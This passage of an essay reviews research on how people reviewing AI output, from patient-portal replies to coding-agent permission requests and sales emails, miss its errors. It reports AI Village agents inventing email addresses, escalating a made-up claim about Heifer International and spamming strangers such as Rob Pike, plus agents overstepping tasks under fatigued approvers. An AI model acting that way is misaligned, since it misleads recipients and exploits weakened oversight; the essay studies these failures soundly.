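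A visible failure made participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop could be largely luck. If it is roughly right, a reviewer who has just caught an embarrassing error will read the next draft carefully but may soon go back to skimming.

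Someone reviewing outreach would normally see many good drafts for each bad one. Psychologists studying visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a known problem in airport baggage screening. In all of the experiments on AI output described here, faults were too common to measure this effect.

| What people checked | Share of items with a hidden fault | Share of faults caught |
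|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients (Biro and colleagues) | 22% | about 33% |
| Mammogram ratings (Dratsch and colleagues) | 30% of the last 40 | 20 to 46%, rising with experience |
| Computer code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 33% | 39% |
| Emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | 57% of the scored items | 31 to 82%, depending on the error |

If the rarity effect holds for text, reviewers at a company where 1 or 2% of drafts are faulty will have lower catch rates than these.

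### Why a better model can lower the catch rate

Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians in their study may have been less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

The catch rate can also fall without any change in the reviewers. Suppose half the faults in a company's drafts are garbled figures and half are breaches of a rule. If reviewers catch each kind at the rate Beck and colleagues found, they catch about 57% of faults overall. If a new model stops garbling figures but still breaks the rules, the catch rate drops to 31%, because the remaining faults are harder to catch. Newer language models do tend to stop making typing errors well before they stop making errors of judgement.

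A better model can reduce the number of faulty messages sent even if reviewers catch a smaller share of the faults, especially where they already catch few. If reviewers catch a third of the faults, two-thirds get through. A new model that makes half as many faults will therefore send out fewer faulty messages than the old one even if every reviewer stops reading, as long as the company sends the same number of messages.

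A better model can lead reviewers to relax, and the danger is greater where review works well. If careful reviewers catch 90 of every 100 faulty messages, 10 go out. If a better model halves the number of faulty messages to 50 but the reviewers relax and catch none, all 50 go out, five times as many as before. A hospital whose nurses check every reply thoroughly therefore has more to lose than a sales team that was already skimming.

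It is uncertain how quickly reviewers relax. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three correct figures at the start and others three wrong ones, expecting the good start to make people careless. The two groups showed no measurable difference in how they handled the next seven figures. Three examples may be too few to build trust, or people may arrive with opinions about AI that so few examples can't change.

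### Who catches more

Many of the experiments that find strong automation bias tested people who had little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence for the bias was much weaker. Several of the other six used online workers, who earn more by going faster, and asked them questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

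Experts also did well in a randomised trial in cardiology. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, and reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most of these, and cardiologists with AMIE made fewer errors overall than those without it. However, the 6.5% includes only hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed.

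Biro's physicians were also experts doing a familiar task, and they missed most of the faults. One difference may be how much attention each case gets. A complex heart patient justifies a long look, while a portal message is one of many in an inbox. Cold emails are closer to the portal message, and the person approving them has less at stake, since a salesperson will care much less about a false detail in a note to one of 1,000 strangers than about insulting a valued customer.

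People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those given sound ones. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

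People who know the subject catch more errors. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not measurably better at checking it.

Beck and colleagues found that a person's attitude to AI predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. This is a problem for companies because the employees who volunteer to run an AI outreach tool are likely to be the ones who like AI. A sales manager who wants errors caught might do better to assign the review to a sceptic.

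### Warnings, explanations and money

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes is not enough to make them catch its errors. Recchia's freelancers knew that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong, and Dissanayake's programmers knew that the automatic checks were incomplete, but both groups still missed many errors. The warnings may have helped a little, since neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison. Encountering a visible failure had no lasting effect either, as participants fixed 39% of silent defects beforehand and 40% afterwards.

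Explanations could help a reviewer spot bad reasoning, but in medicine they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit and additional step-by-step reasoning from the AI did not restore it. The explanation comes from the same system as the error, so a model that has invented a funding round can also cite it as a reason to write that week.

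Highlighting the facts behind an answer has a similar drawback: in the *HoT* experiment, it saved time but also raised trust in wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues gave half of their 106 freelancers a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its own answer. Those with the list scored 73%, against 74% for those without it, and they did significantly worse in the first and larger of two rounds. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert, and a reviewer with a poor checklist can spend all 20 minutes confirming things that were never in doubt.

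In another of their experiments, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5, an older model, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it did make people more likely to be right when the model was wrong, and those are the errors that review is meant to catch. An outreach tool could similarly show each draft with the best reason not to send it, though reviewers would have more to read.

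Extra pay has done little. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants and saw no effect, perhaps because the sum was small. Recchia and colleagues paid their second round of freelancers $15 for each correct answer, but the freelancers still became more confident in wrong answers after researching them. The money may not have helped because they were already trying.

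The effort of rejecting a draft also affects how many errors people catch. When Beck and colleagues required people to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, people let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. That result is worse for outreach, where deleting a good email loses one contact but sending a bad one may do much more harm. A button that stops a message without asking for a replacement avoids this problem.

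Showing people their own mistakes may work better. Halfway through Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got the feedback, so practice could account for part of the rise, but it is still the largest improvement in any of these experiments. An organisation that seeds faults in its review queue already has the results it would need to give reviewers this feedback.

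### Judging before seeing the draft

Reviewers might be misled less by an AI draft if they formed their own view before seeing it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this idea with 150 people who judged defendants in three invented criminal cases. A supposed AI system assessed guilt correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and half judged it afterwards. The wrong assessment reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgement.

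Agudo and colleagues cite similar findings from other studies. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better than those who saw it first, although the suggestion influenced both groups. Green and Chen found that people who predicted a defendant's behaviour both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate were the most accurate.

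*What is Human in Judgment?* suggests how much bias remains when people give their own answer before seeing an AI's. Members of the American public switched from their own answer to a wrong one on an AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. These figures are far below the failure rates of people who started from an AI's answer, but those people did different tasks, and this experiment had no group that saw the advice first.

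This remedy has the most consistent support, but it also takes the most work. People can record a verdict of guilty or not guilty in a moment, but the equivalent for an email would be to write the email themselves, which would leave little reason to have a draft.

A quicker version is to write down only what the message has to achieve. Before opening a draft, a nurse could note how urgent the patient's problem is, and a salesperson could note why this person should hear from the company. The email experiment offers some indirect support, since replies were most likely to lack a key point when participants gave the AI no input. That comparison held after allowing for differences between people and between emails, but participants chose whether to type anything, so it isn't proof. For unsolicited outreach, the note might take ten seconds, and if the salesperson can't think of a reason to write,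 the message has a problem that proofreading wouldn't reveal.

### Which of these results will last

The models in several of these experiments are long out of date. Chen's figure of 7.1% for drafts that could cause severe harm describes GPT-4 in 2023 and does not measure how often a current system misjudges urgency. Current models seldom misspell a medicine's name, which was one of the four faults in Biro's study. How often drafts need correcting has to be measured again for each new model and each kind of message.

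The catch rates should go out of date more slowly. Beck and colleagues wrote their "AI" suggestions by hand, and Dratsch's mammogram software and Agudo's guilt assessor did not exist. These experiments measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, and a new model doesn't change the people. The tendency to defer to such advice is also older than language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that earlier research found it in aviation, and that its strength varies with three things a company can change: the task, the interface and who is accountable.

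People could catch some errors by questioning older models and noticing inconsistencies, but this method depended on the models' weakness and may already be disappearing. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, people reached the right answer 72 times although the model's original answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found that in 40 of those conversations, the person had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. In another 20, the model had simply given the right answer this time. Errors are much harder to find through questioning when a model is consistently wrong, and reviewers who read an email once and approve it have no chance to question the model.

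## What happens when reviewing AI drafts is daily work?

Clinicians who find AI drafts in their everyday inbox mostly ignore them. In the early American pilots, they used roughly 12 to 20% of the drafts and rewrote much of what they used. This is surprising given Biro's simulation, in which doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Both results can be true, but the reason matters because someone who approves sales emails all day may lack whatever protected the clinics.

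### What the hospitals recorded

Hospital record systems log when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it, so researchers can see what clinicians did without asking them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the first American pilots, including those led by English, Afshar and Garcia, which all used GPT-4. Two longer American pilots followed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Soumik Mandal and colleagues, 2025) covers one at a health system in New York City, and *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) covers one across 13 outpatient specialties. In the Netherlands, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues followed clinicians at Groningen's university hospital (*AI-generated draft replies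 to patient messages*, 2025).

| Pilot | Who took part | Drafts used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | 119 staff | 12% | Not measured |
| Afshar and colleagues | 27 doctors, later also 17 nurses | 17.5%, later 35.8% | Not measured |
| Garcia and colleagues | 162 staff, summer 2023 | 20% | No change |
| Mandal and colleagues | 75 staff, October 2023 to August 2024 | 19.4% | About 7% faster with a draft |
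| *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* | 323 staff, August 2023 to July 2024 | 38% | 13 seconds faster on average |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | 100 clinicians, March to June 2024 | 58% | No significant change |

These pilots tested models that are now two or three generations old. Today's models would surely write better drafts, but how busy people handle them may change more slowly.

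Clinicians can also be counted as "using" a draft when they keep very little of its text. The Groningen clinicians pressed the button to start from the draft for 529 of their 919 replies, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227, a quarter of all replies. Some of the other button presses may have been accidental. Afshar's team found that only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, and the live pilots among them showed the same pattern of low use, near-universal editing and inconsistent time savings.

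### Why the work didn't get much faster

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) had the strongest design. In the summer of 2023, 52 primary care doctors at UC San Diego volunteered, 43% of those invited. Twenty-five, chosen at random, got AI drafts immediately and the other 27 got them three weeks later, while 70 colleagues who hadn't volunteered got none. Across 10,679 replies, the drafts were associated with a 21.8% increase in reading time and a 17.9% increase in reply length. Reply time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance.

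Reading time ran until the doctor began a reply, so it included any time spent looking at the draft. The Groningen figures also show, more clearly, that using a draft replaced some writing time with reading time. Clinicians who chose a blank reply took a median of 34 seconds before they started and 88 seconds to write. Those who kept a good part of the draft took 53 seconds before they started and 74 seconds to write. In total, the two groups took 157 and 153 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

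In New York, replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, against 355 for the rest, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Clinicians chose when to use a draft and may have picked the easier messages, so the drafts need not have caused the whole difference. Even if they did, the time spent looking at unused drafts could cancel the saving. About 19 of every 100 replies start from a draft, which at 24 seconds each saves just under eight minutes in total. Glancing at the other 81 drafts for six seconds each would take slightly longer than that. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, and someone will have spent time glancing at some of those too.

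In the 323-person pilot, support staff saved 23 seconds per message and clinicians saved 3. Support staff often handle appointments and paperwork, where they can check a draft by glancing at the calendar, whereas a clinician has to decide whether the advice is sound. Checking a sales email is closer to the support staff's task when the only facts in it are a company's name and size. It becomes more like the clinician's when the email makes claims about what the recipient's business needs.

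Small edits don't guarantee quick work either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the content but didn't report significant time savings, because they were still responsible for every line and had to verify the parts they left unchanged.

Some clinicians liked the drafts anyway. HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* reports that in Garcia's five-week pilot at Stanford, reading and writing times stayed the same, but the average task load score fell from 61.31 to 47.26 and the average work exhaustion score from 1.95 to 1.62. The pilot had no comparison group, and the survey includes only 73 of the 162 staff, who may have been the more enthusiastic ones. Still, it is plausible that the drafts made the work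 feel easier without making it faster. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that starting a reply may take less mental effort when there is already text on the screen.

### Would newer drafts need less editing?

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) draws on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at Dartmouth Health, a rural hospital network. The network did not use the study's models for live messages, and the results include no data on how long doctors spent editing. The study is easy to misread, as the university's news story about it, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

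Seegmiller and colleagues set aside about 144,000 of the conversations for training models and used three sets of 100 to 300 messages each for the tests. They had language models draft replies to messages that clinicians had answered themselves. Another model then matched each draft to the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and counted what the clinician would have had to add or delete to turn the draft into that reply. The best systems would have spared the clinician 25 to 26% of the editing.

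By comparison, when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it spared only 24% of the writing. The figure comes from just 40 messages with three expert replies each, but it suggests that clinicians would rewrite about three-quarters of a competent colleague's answer too. Much of the editing in the live pilots may therefore have reflected taste, or two sound ways to treat the same complaint, rather than errors in the drafts.

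The drafts asked about symptoms less often than clinicians did and gave medical assessments more often, a difference that matters for safety. Small models without special instructions asked about symptoms in 2% of their replies and gave an assessment in 89%, compared with 36% and 34% for clinicians. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might call for a change of diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

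The example in Dartmouth's story shows what a doctor asks without an AI draft to start from, although the story describes the doctor as replacing the AI's advice. The study used the clinicians' replies as a reference to compare the drafts with. A doctor who read the dietary advice first might have asked the same question, or might have tidied up the advice and sent it.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only once doctors edit less than 30% of the content. His guess leaves out the time doctors spend checking text that needs no edits.

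*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-drafted replies to 51 messages that cancer patients had sent to the Mayo Clinic between January and March 2026. Some drafts came from Epic, the company behind the most common inbox tool in these studies, and others from two newer systems that Mayo runs itself, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six clinicians, who didn't know which system had written which reply, judged that about 70% of the Mayo drafts needed no editing, compared with about 28% of Epic's.

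Mayo's systems probably did better partly because they could search the hospital's full records and its radiotherapy database, while Epic's tool got a selection of patient information. The researchers also left out messages that depended on attached images or earlier conversations the models couldn't see. The clinicians filled in a survey but didn't send anything, and Cao and colleagues didn't measure editing time or safety. Models have improved since GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so 70% may well be too low for a current system on messages like these.

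The six clinicians agreed only weakly on which drafts were correct, even with the patients' records open. Their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a draft is correct.

### Why clinicians reject most drafts but miss most faults

The simplest explanation is that a clinician who ignores a draft often hasn't judged its quality. At UC San Diego, the typical reading time rose by about five seconds when drafts appeared, enough to read about 20 words at an ordinary pace. Two of the drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues print in full run to 103 and 160 words, which would take about 26 and 40 seconds. Some doctors may have read the rest after starting the reply, but reply time didn't go up. Most seem to have looked at the first line or two and decided whether the draft would be convenient to use, which can mean rejecting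 a good one.

The software made it harder to tell whether a doctor had checked a draft or only used it. At UC San Diego, drafts ended by default with a statement that the named doctor had reviewed and edited the message, even though the doctor had not yet read it.

Many of the early drafts were also obviously bad. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, a 2025 analysis of AI replies in primary care, the model had access to a patient's medications but not the notes from clinic visits. A doctor who remembers last week's visit will notice at once that the draft doesn't account for it. Some of the doctors at UC San Diego complained that drafts kept recommending appointments. Discarding such drafts is useful, and it fits the earlier finding that the drafts clinicians used contained fewer errors than the ones they discarded. But it doesn't train clinicians to catch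 errors in drafts that otherwise look fine, as Biro's faulty drafts did.

Dictated medical notes give the same impression. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. No experiment on AI-drafted messages had nearly as good a result. However, speech recognition often garbles words, which makes the errors easy to notice.

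When clinicians did use a draft, some revised it carefully. In reply to a patient with a painful elbow, one draft raised the possibility of an X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept the opening sentence, explained that an X-ray would be unlikely to show much without a recent injury, and asked the patient to come in first. In another reply, the doctor kept the small talk about the Fourth of July and a trip to Thailand but changed the parts about the dose and the blood tests. Both examples show substantive review in a live inbox by doctors who evidently knew what they wanted to tell the patient, but Tai-Seale and colleagues chose them, so they can't show how often such review happened.

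Self-selection probably plays a part too. Fewer than half of the doctors invited at UC San Diego took part, and Groningen gave access only to clinicians who had completed an online course. More important, clinicians in live use decide for each message whether to use the draft. If they write their own answer whenever they feel unsure, the drafts that reach patients will mostly be ones that a clinician already trusted, which are the conditions for automation bias. No pilot seems to have tested this by giving some clinicians a draft they couldn't decline, as a test would require.

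The last and least satisfying explanation is that live studies show few faults getting past reviewers because hardly anyone has looked for them. In Hu and colleagues' summary, the outcomes for the pilots by Afshar, English, Garcia and Tai-Seale include use, editing, time, length, burnout and willingness to recommend the tool, but not a count of faults in the replies patients received. To count them, a second clinician would have to compare sent messages with the patients' records, which is slow and might embarrass the hospital.

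*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a small audit of a related task, in which one of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who each worked from that draft, five removed the false entry and the least experienced left it in. A single error can't establish how often reviewers catch mistakes, but every hospital that uses such a tool could do the same audit on a larger scale.

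If these explanations are right, low use has protected patients as much as careful checking has. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 replies and clinicians use 200 of them, of which 5% are faulty. If they miss two-thirds of the faulty replies, as Biro's doctors did, about seven go out. If the drafts then improve so much that clinicians use 700, of which only 3% are faulty, 14 go out at the same catch rate. These numbers are invented, but the Mayo survey suggests that use could rise this far. Whether patients would be better off depends on how many faults clinicians would have made if they had written the extra 500 replies themselves, and none of the live pilots measured that either.

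Outreach has less of this protection. A nurse who dislikes a draft can write the reply without it, but a salesperson with 200 drafts can't write 200 emails instead. If they discarded 80% of the drafts, their manager would blame them or the software. Deleting a cold email is still easier than discarding a reply to a patient, because nobody is waiting for the email. A sales team that wants substantive review could therefore let people delete drafts without counting it against them.

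### When reviewing is most of the job

The clinicians in these pilots had about as many patients to answer as before, plus a draft they could ignore. AI gives other reviewers more to review. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe offices where colleagues who know how to prompt an AI system produce reports and proposals on subjects they don't understand, then pass them to an expert for a "sanity check". A plausible 50-page report takes 15 to 30 minutes to generate and hours to correct. By their account, the person who created a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and AI has reversed those shares.

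Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington write that experts who review AI drafts daily suffer from burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes have to "let it go". When experts leave, they may be replaced by more junior staff, who trust AI more readily and sign off faster. Companies are also hiring fewer juniors, so it is unclear where the next experts will come from.

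Tate and Yang's commentary rests on thin evidence, namely a panel discussion with people from industry that the university held for business students, and conversations with organisations. They cite no underlying study and give no sample, interview method or figures for burnout or turnover. The shift from 80/20 to 20/80 seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement.

Parts of the account fit better evidence. Less experienced radiologists followed wrong AI advice far more often than experienced ones, beginners fixed fewer silent defects in code, and the doctor who let the imaginary splint through was the most junior of the six. So if overload drives out experienced reviewers, catch rates should fall even if policies don't change. The claim about burnout is harder to reconcile with Garcia's pilot, in which exhaustion fell. One likely difference is control over the volume. A doctor can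 use or ignore an optional draft, while an expert who has to approve whatever colleagues generate has a workload that those colleagues can multiply with almost no effort.

For most reviewers of outreach, software or a manager decides how many drafts arrive. These drafts are shorter than a 50-page report, and many don't need an expert to review them. Nobody seems to have followed such a team for a year to measure turnover and changes in the share of errors they catch.

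### People who approve an agent's actions

The largest body of data on routine approval comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. For a long time, it asked permission first unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to approval fatigue, "where people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

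Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* takes this figure as an admission that the human in the loop isn't working. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, puts the approval rate at 97%.

Neither number proves carelessness. Most requests are for harmless actions, such as running a test, so a programmer who studied each one would still approve nearly all of them. An approval rate, like a refusal rate for emails, doesn't measure how many faults got through.

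Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts a task, so they are able to say no. But a programmer can reject a safe and competent plan because they would rather do the job another way, and they seldom have that kind of preference about whether to run a test. This suggests that people engage with a request when they have an opinion about its subject. A salesperson might likewise argue with the plan for a campaign and then approve the 500 resulting emails with little scrutiny.

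Anthropic planted errors to measure attention. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

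This is by far the strongest evidence of approval fatigue, and the result is worse than the catch rate in Biro's simulation. But it comes from a company that was explaining why it would stop asking users for permission by default and let an automated check decide instead. The testers were also working on a practice project, where a destroyed file would not have mattered to them. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%, since testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even so, 13.6% would be reassuring only if the artificial setup had distorted the result a great deal.

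The fall within a session supports the hypothesis that people review less closely as requests pile up, which appears in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents. The study also suggests that people who watch an agent and interrupt it when necessary examine its requests less closely.

Over months, users let AI agents act with fewer approval requests. New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the share is above 40%, Resilient Cyber reports. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Some of them evidently still supervise the agent, but by watching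 for trouble instead of reading each request.

Others seem to have been worn down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about coding agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions in advance, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to decide, for example by showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do to their files. People who report problems aren't typical users, so these counts can't show how common either problem is. But in Anthropic's own data, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, which suggests that allowing actions in advance is very common.

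Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants' scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The paper warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may only show that the user is tired. It also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task.

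### When the action is an email

An email is in one way easier to review than a command. The reviewer sees exactly what the recipient will see and needs no technical skill to notice that it is rude, while a person who approves a script may not know what it contains. This is a reason to expect a catch rate above 13.6% for faults that are visible in the text. It doesn't apply to false claims about the recipient or messages that should never have gone to that person, because the text looks normal in both cases.

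Most of the other differences make email riskier. A programmer can often restore an old version of a file, so it can be sensible to let an agent run and step in when something looks odd. That approach fails with email because 300 people may have read the agent's mistaken description of a product before the salesperson notices the error, and apologizing means sending them another unwanted message.

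Errors in code also tend to show up, because the program crashes or a test fails. Someone who receives an email with an invented compliment usually just deletes it, which looks to the sender the same as a sound email that got no answer. The reviewer who approved it never learns of the mistake, so nothing prompts them to be more careful.

"Don't ask again" is a poor fit too. Rerunning an approved test does much the same thing each time, but the next email may be very different from the one a reviewer approved. Broad permissions already cause trouble in programming. Among Claude Code's active command-line users, 43% have written rules that allow anything in a general-purpose language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. A sales manager who lets an agent send all "follow-ups" without review has done something similar, since a follow-up can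 contain any claim.

Finally, the harm from a careless approval falls on someone other than the reviewer. A programmer who approves a bad command usually damages their own project, and many still approve too quickly. Some people take more care when others are affected. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, quotes an engineer called Kai who lets the agent act without approval for all of his own coding. When it reviews other teams' code on his behalf, he goes back to checking each review before it is sent. Kai is one satisfied customer in a company's marketing, but his rule is sensible, and he has good reason to keep it because he will have to work with those colleagues again. A salesperson has less reason to take that care, because they will never meet most of the people on a list of 1,000.

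## What harms can a careful check of each message miss?

A salesperson who carefully checked every email would still miss some harms, because they aren't visible in any single draft. The recipient may not want to hear from the sender at all. The reviewer works for the sender, whose interests can conflict with the recipient's. Messages that are harmless individually can mislead or overwhelm people when thousands are sent.

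### Thank-you notes nobody asked for

AI Village is an experiment run by the non-profit Sage. It gives AI agents from several companies their own computers and email accounts, a shared group chat and a series of goals, and lets the public watch.

AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, posted in November 2025, reports that four AI agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. The agents' goals that autumn included reducing global poverty and creating a popular puzzle game. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Most of the 300 contained errors or made-up claims.

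One of these claims became more exaggerated from email to email. The agents had built an online tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International had declined it. One agent told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. Tens of emails later, another agent wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally. A reviewer who had Heifer's reply would have easily caught the error, but one who saw only the latest draft would have found the claim plausible.

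The next batch of emails was harder to fault. On 22 December the organisers asked the agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could, and to get confirmation that people appreciated them. According to the AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and educators. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts and received one confirmed positive response, from someone with a chair-caning business.

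Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, received his email that day. Willison (2025) reproduces it in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The email thanked Pike for Go, for his part in a standard that lets computers store text in most of the world's languages, and for his books. It was polite and specific, and it disclosed that an AI had sent it. Pike responded in a public post, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Guido van Rossum, who created the language Python, also received a thank-you email and replied with the word "Stop."

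Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argued that the organisers had worried about the wrong thing in November. He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the problem was letting them email strangers "without any human review". He also made the stronger demand that deciding to take up a stranger's time should remain "a uniquely human decision".

Human review could have stopped many of the November emails, because they contained false claims. But a reviewer who was asked only whether the email to Pike was fit to send would probably have approved it. The draft didn't show that the agent had found his address in the technical record of a change to Go's code, a technique that also works on people who hide their address on their profile.

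To stop that email, the reviewer would have had to ask whether Pike wanted to hear from an AI at all. Nobody could know for certain, and the chair caner's warm reply shows that some people welcome such emails. The best evidence was that more than 100 emails had drawn almost no sign of appreciation. Silence doesn't prove annoyance, but the next email was unlikely to be welcome. A reviewer who reads drafts one at a time doesn't see that record unless the software shows it.

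Editing the note wouldn't have helped either, because a thank-you note matters mainly when somebody is grateful, and Willison doubts that one from an AI can feel meaningful. Having an organiser read and approve the note would have been little better, since Pike would then have known that a person had agreed to let software thank him.

Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied to Willison that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently. He said the organisers had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and conceded they should probably have done so earlier. He also thought the emails had wasted very little time. That is probably true of each email, but almost any sender of unwanted email could say the same.

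By June 2026, the organisers had gone further and required agents to request approval before contacting anyone who hadn't written to them first, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. The agent submits the recipient's name and the message content, and the organisers approve the request only if the message would provide "substantial value" to the recipient. They introduced the system because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it.

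This works like any other approval system, except that the reviewer has a better question to answer. That question would probably have stopped the email to Pike. The organisers sell nothing to the people their agents write to, so they lose little by rejecting a draft. A salesperson who asked the same question honestly would have to discard a good part of the day's drafts.

### Agents that say what they are

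By the summer of 2026, AI agents were emailing strangers to sell things. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, Jay describes receiving two of these emails on 31 August. Jay makes DB Pro, a program for working with databases, and had mentioned it 13 days earlier in a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

One email came from Razzlo, an agent on iLands, the platform "Christopher" also used. Razzlo named DB Pro's competitors and offered a report on them for $20. The other email came from an agent that does marketing for a company called Organ. That agent quoted Jay's remark that two customers had switched from a rival product, noted that DB Pro was 40% off, and asked whether the discount was making up for a lack of marketing.

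Both agents disclosed that they were AI, and Jay much preferred this to an automated email posing as a personal note. He could not fault Razzlo's targeting and thought Organ's email was decent, if slightly unfair, but he hadn't wanted either email. He compares them to recorded sales calls, which don't become welcome just because the recording is disclosed. Recipients have also already started reading an email by the time they see the disclosure.

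Kgomo, who received the email from "Christopher" a week later, noticed that good emails can be more of a burden than bad ones. Readers can dismiss a generic pitch after half a sentence, but a specific criticism of their own product makes them think about whether it is right. A reviewer who checks the facts and sharpens the argument of an unwanted email may therefore cause it to take up more of the recipient's time.

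Jay and Kgomo are two recipients who cared enough about automated outreach to write about it, so they can't show how most people react. Jay accepts that an automated message can be useful and might lead to introductions that wouldn't otherwise happen. He suggests, among other rules, that an agent contact only people its owner would have contacted personally. A reviewer could apply that rule to the recipient's name alone, before the software drafts anything.

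### Whose interests the reviewer serves

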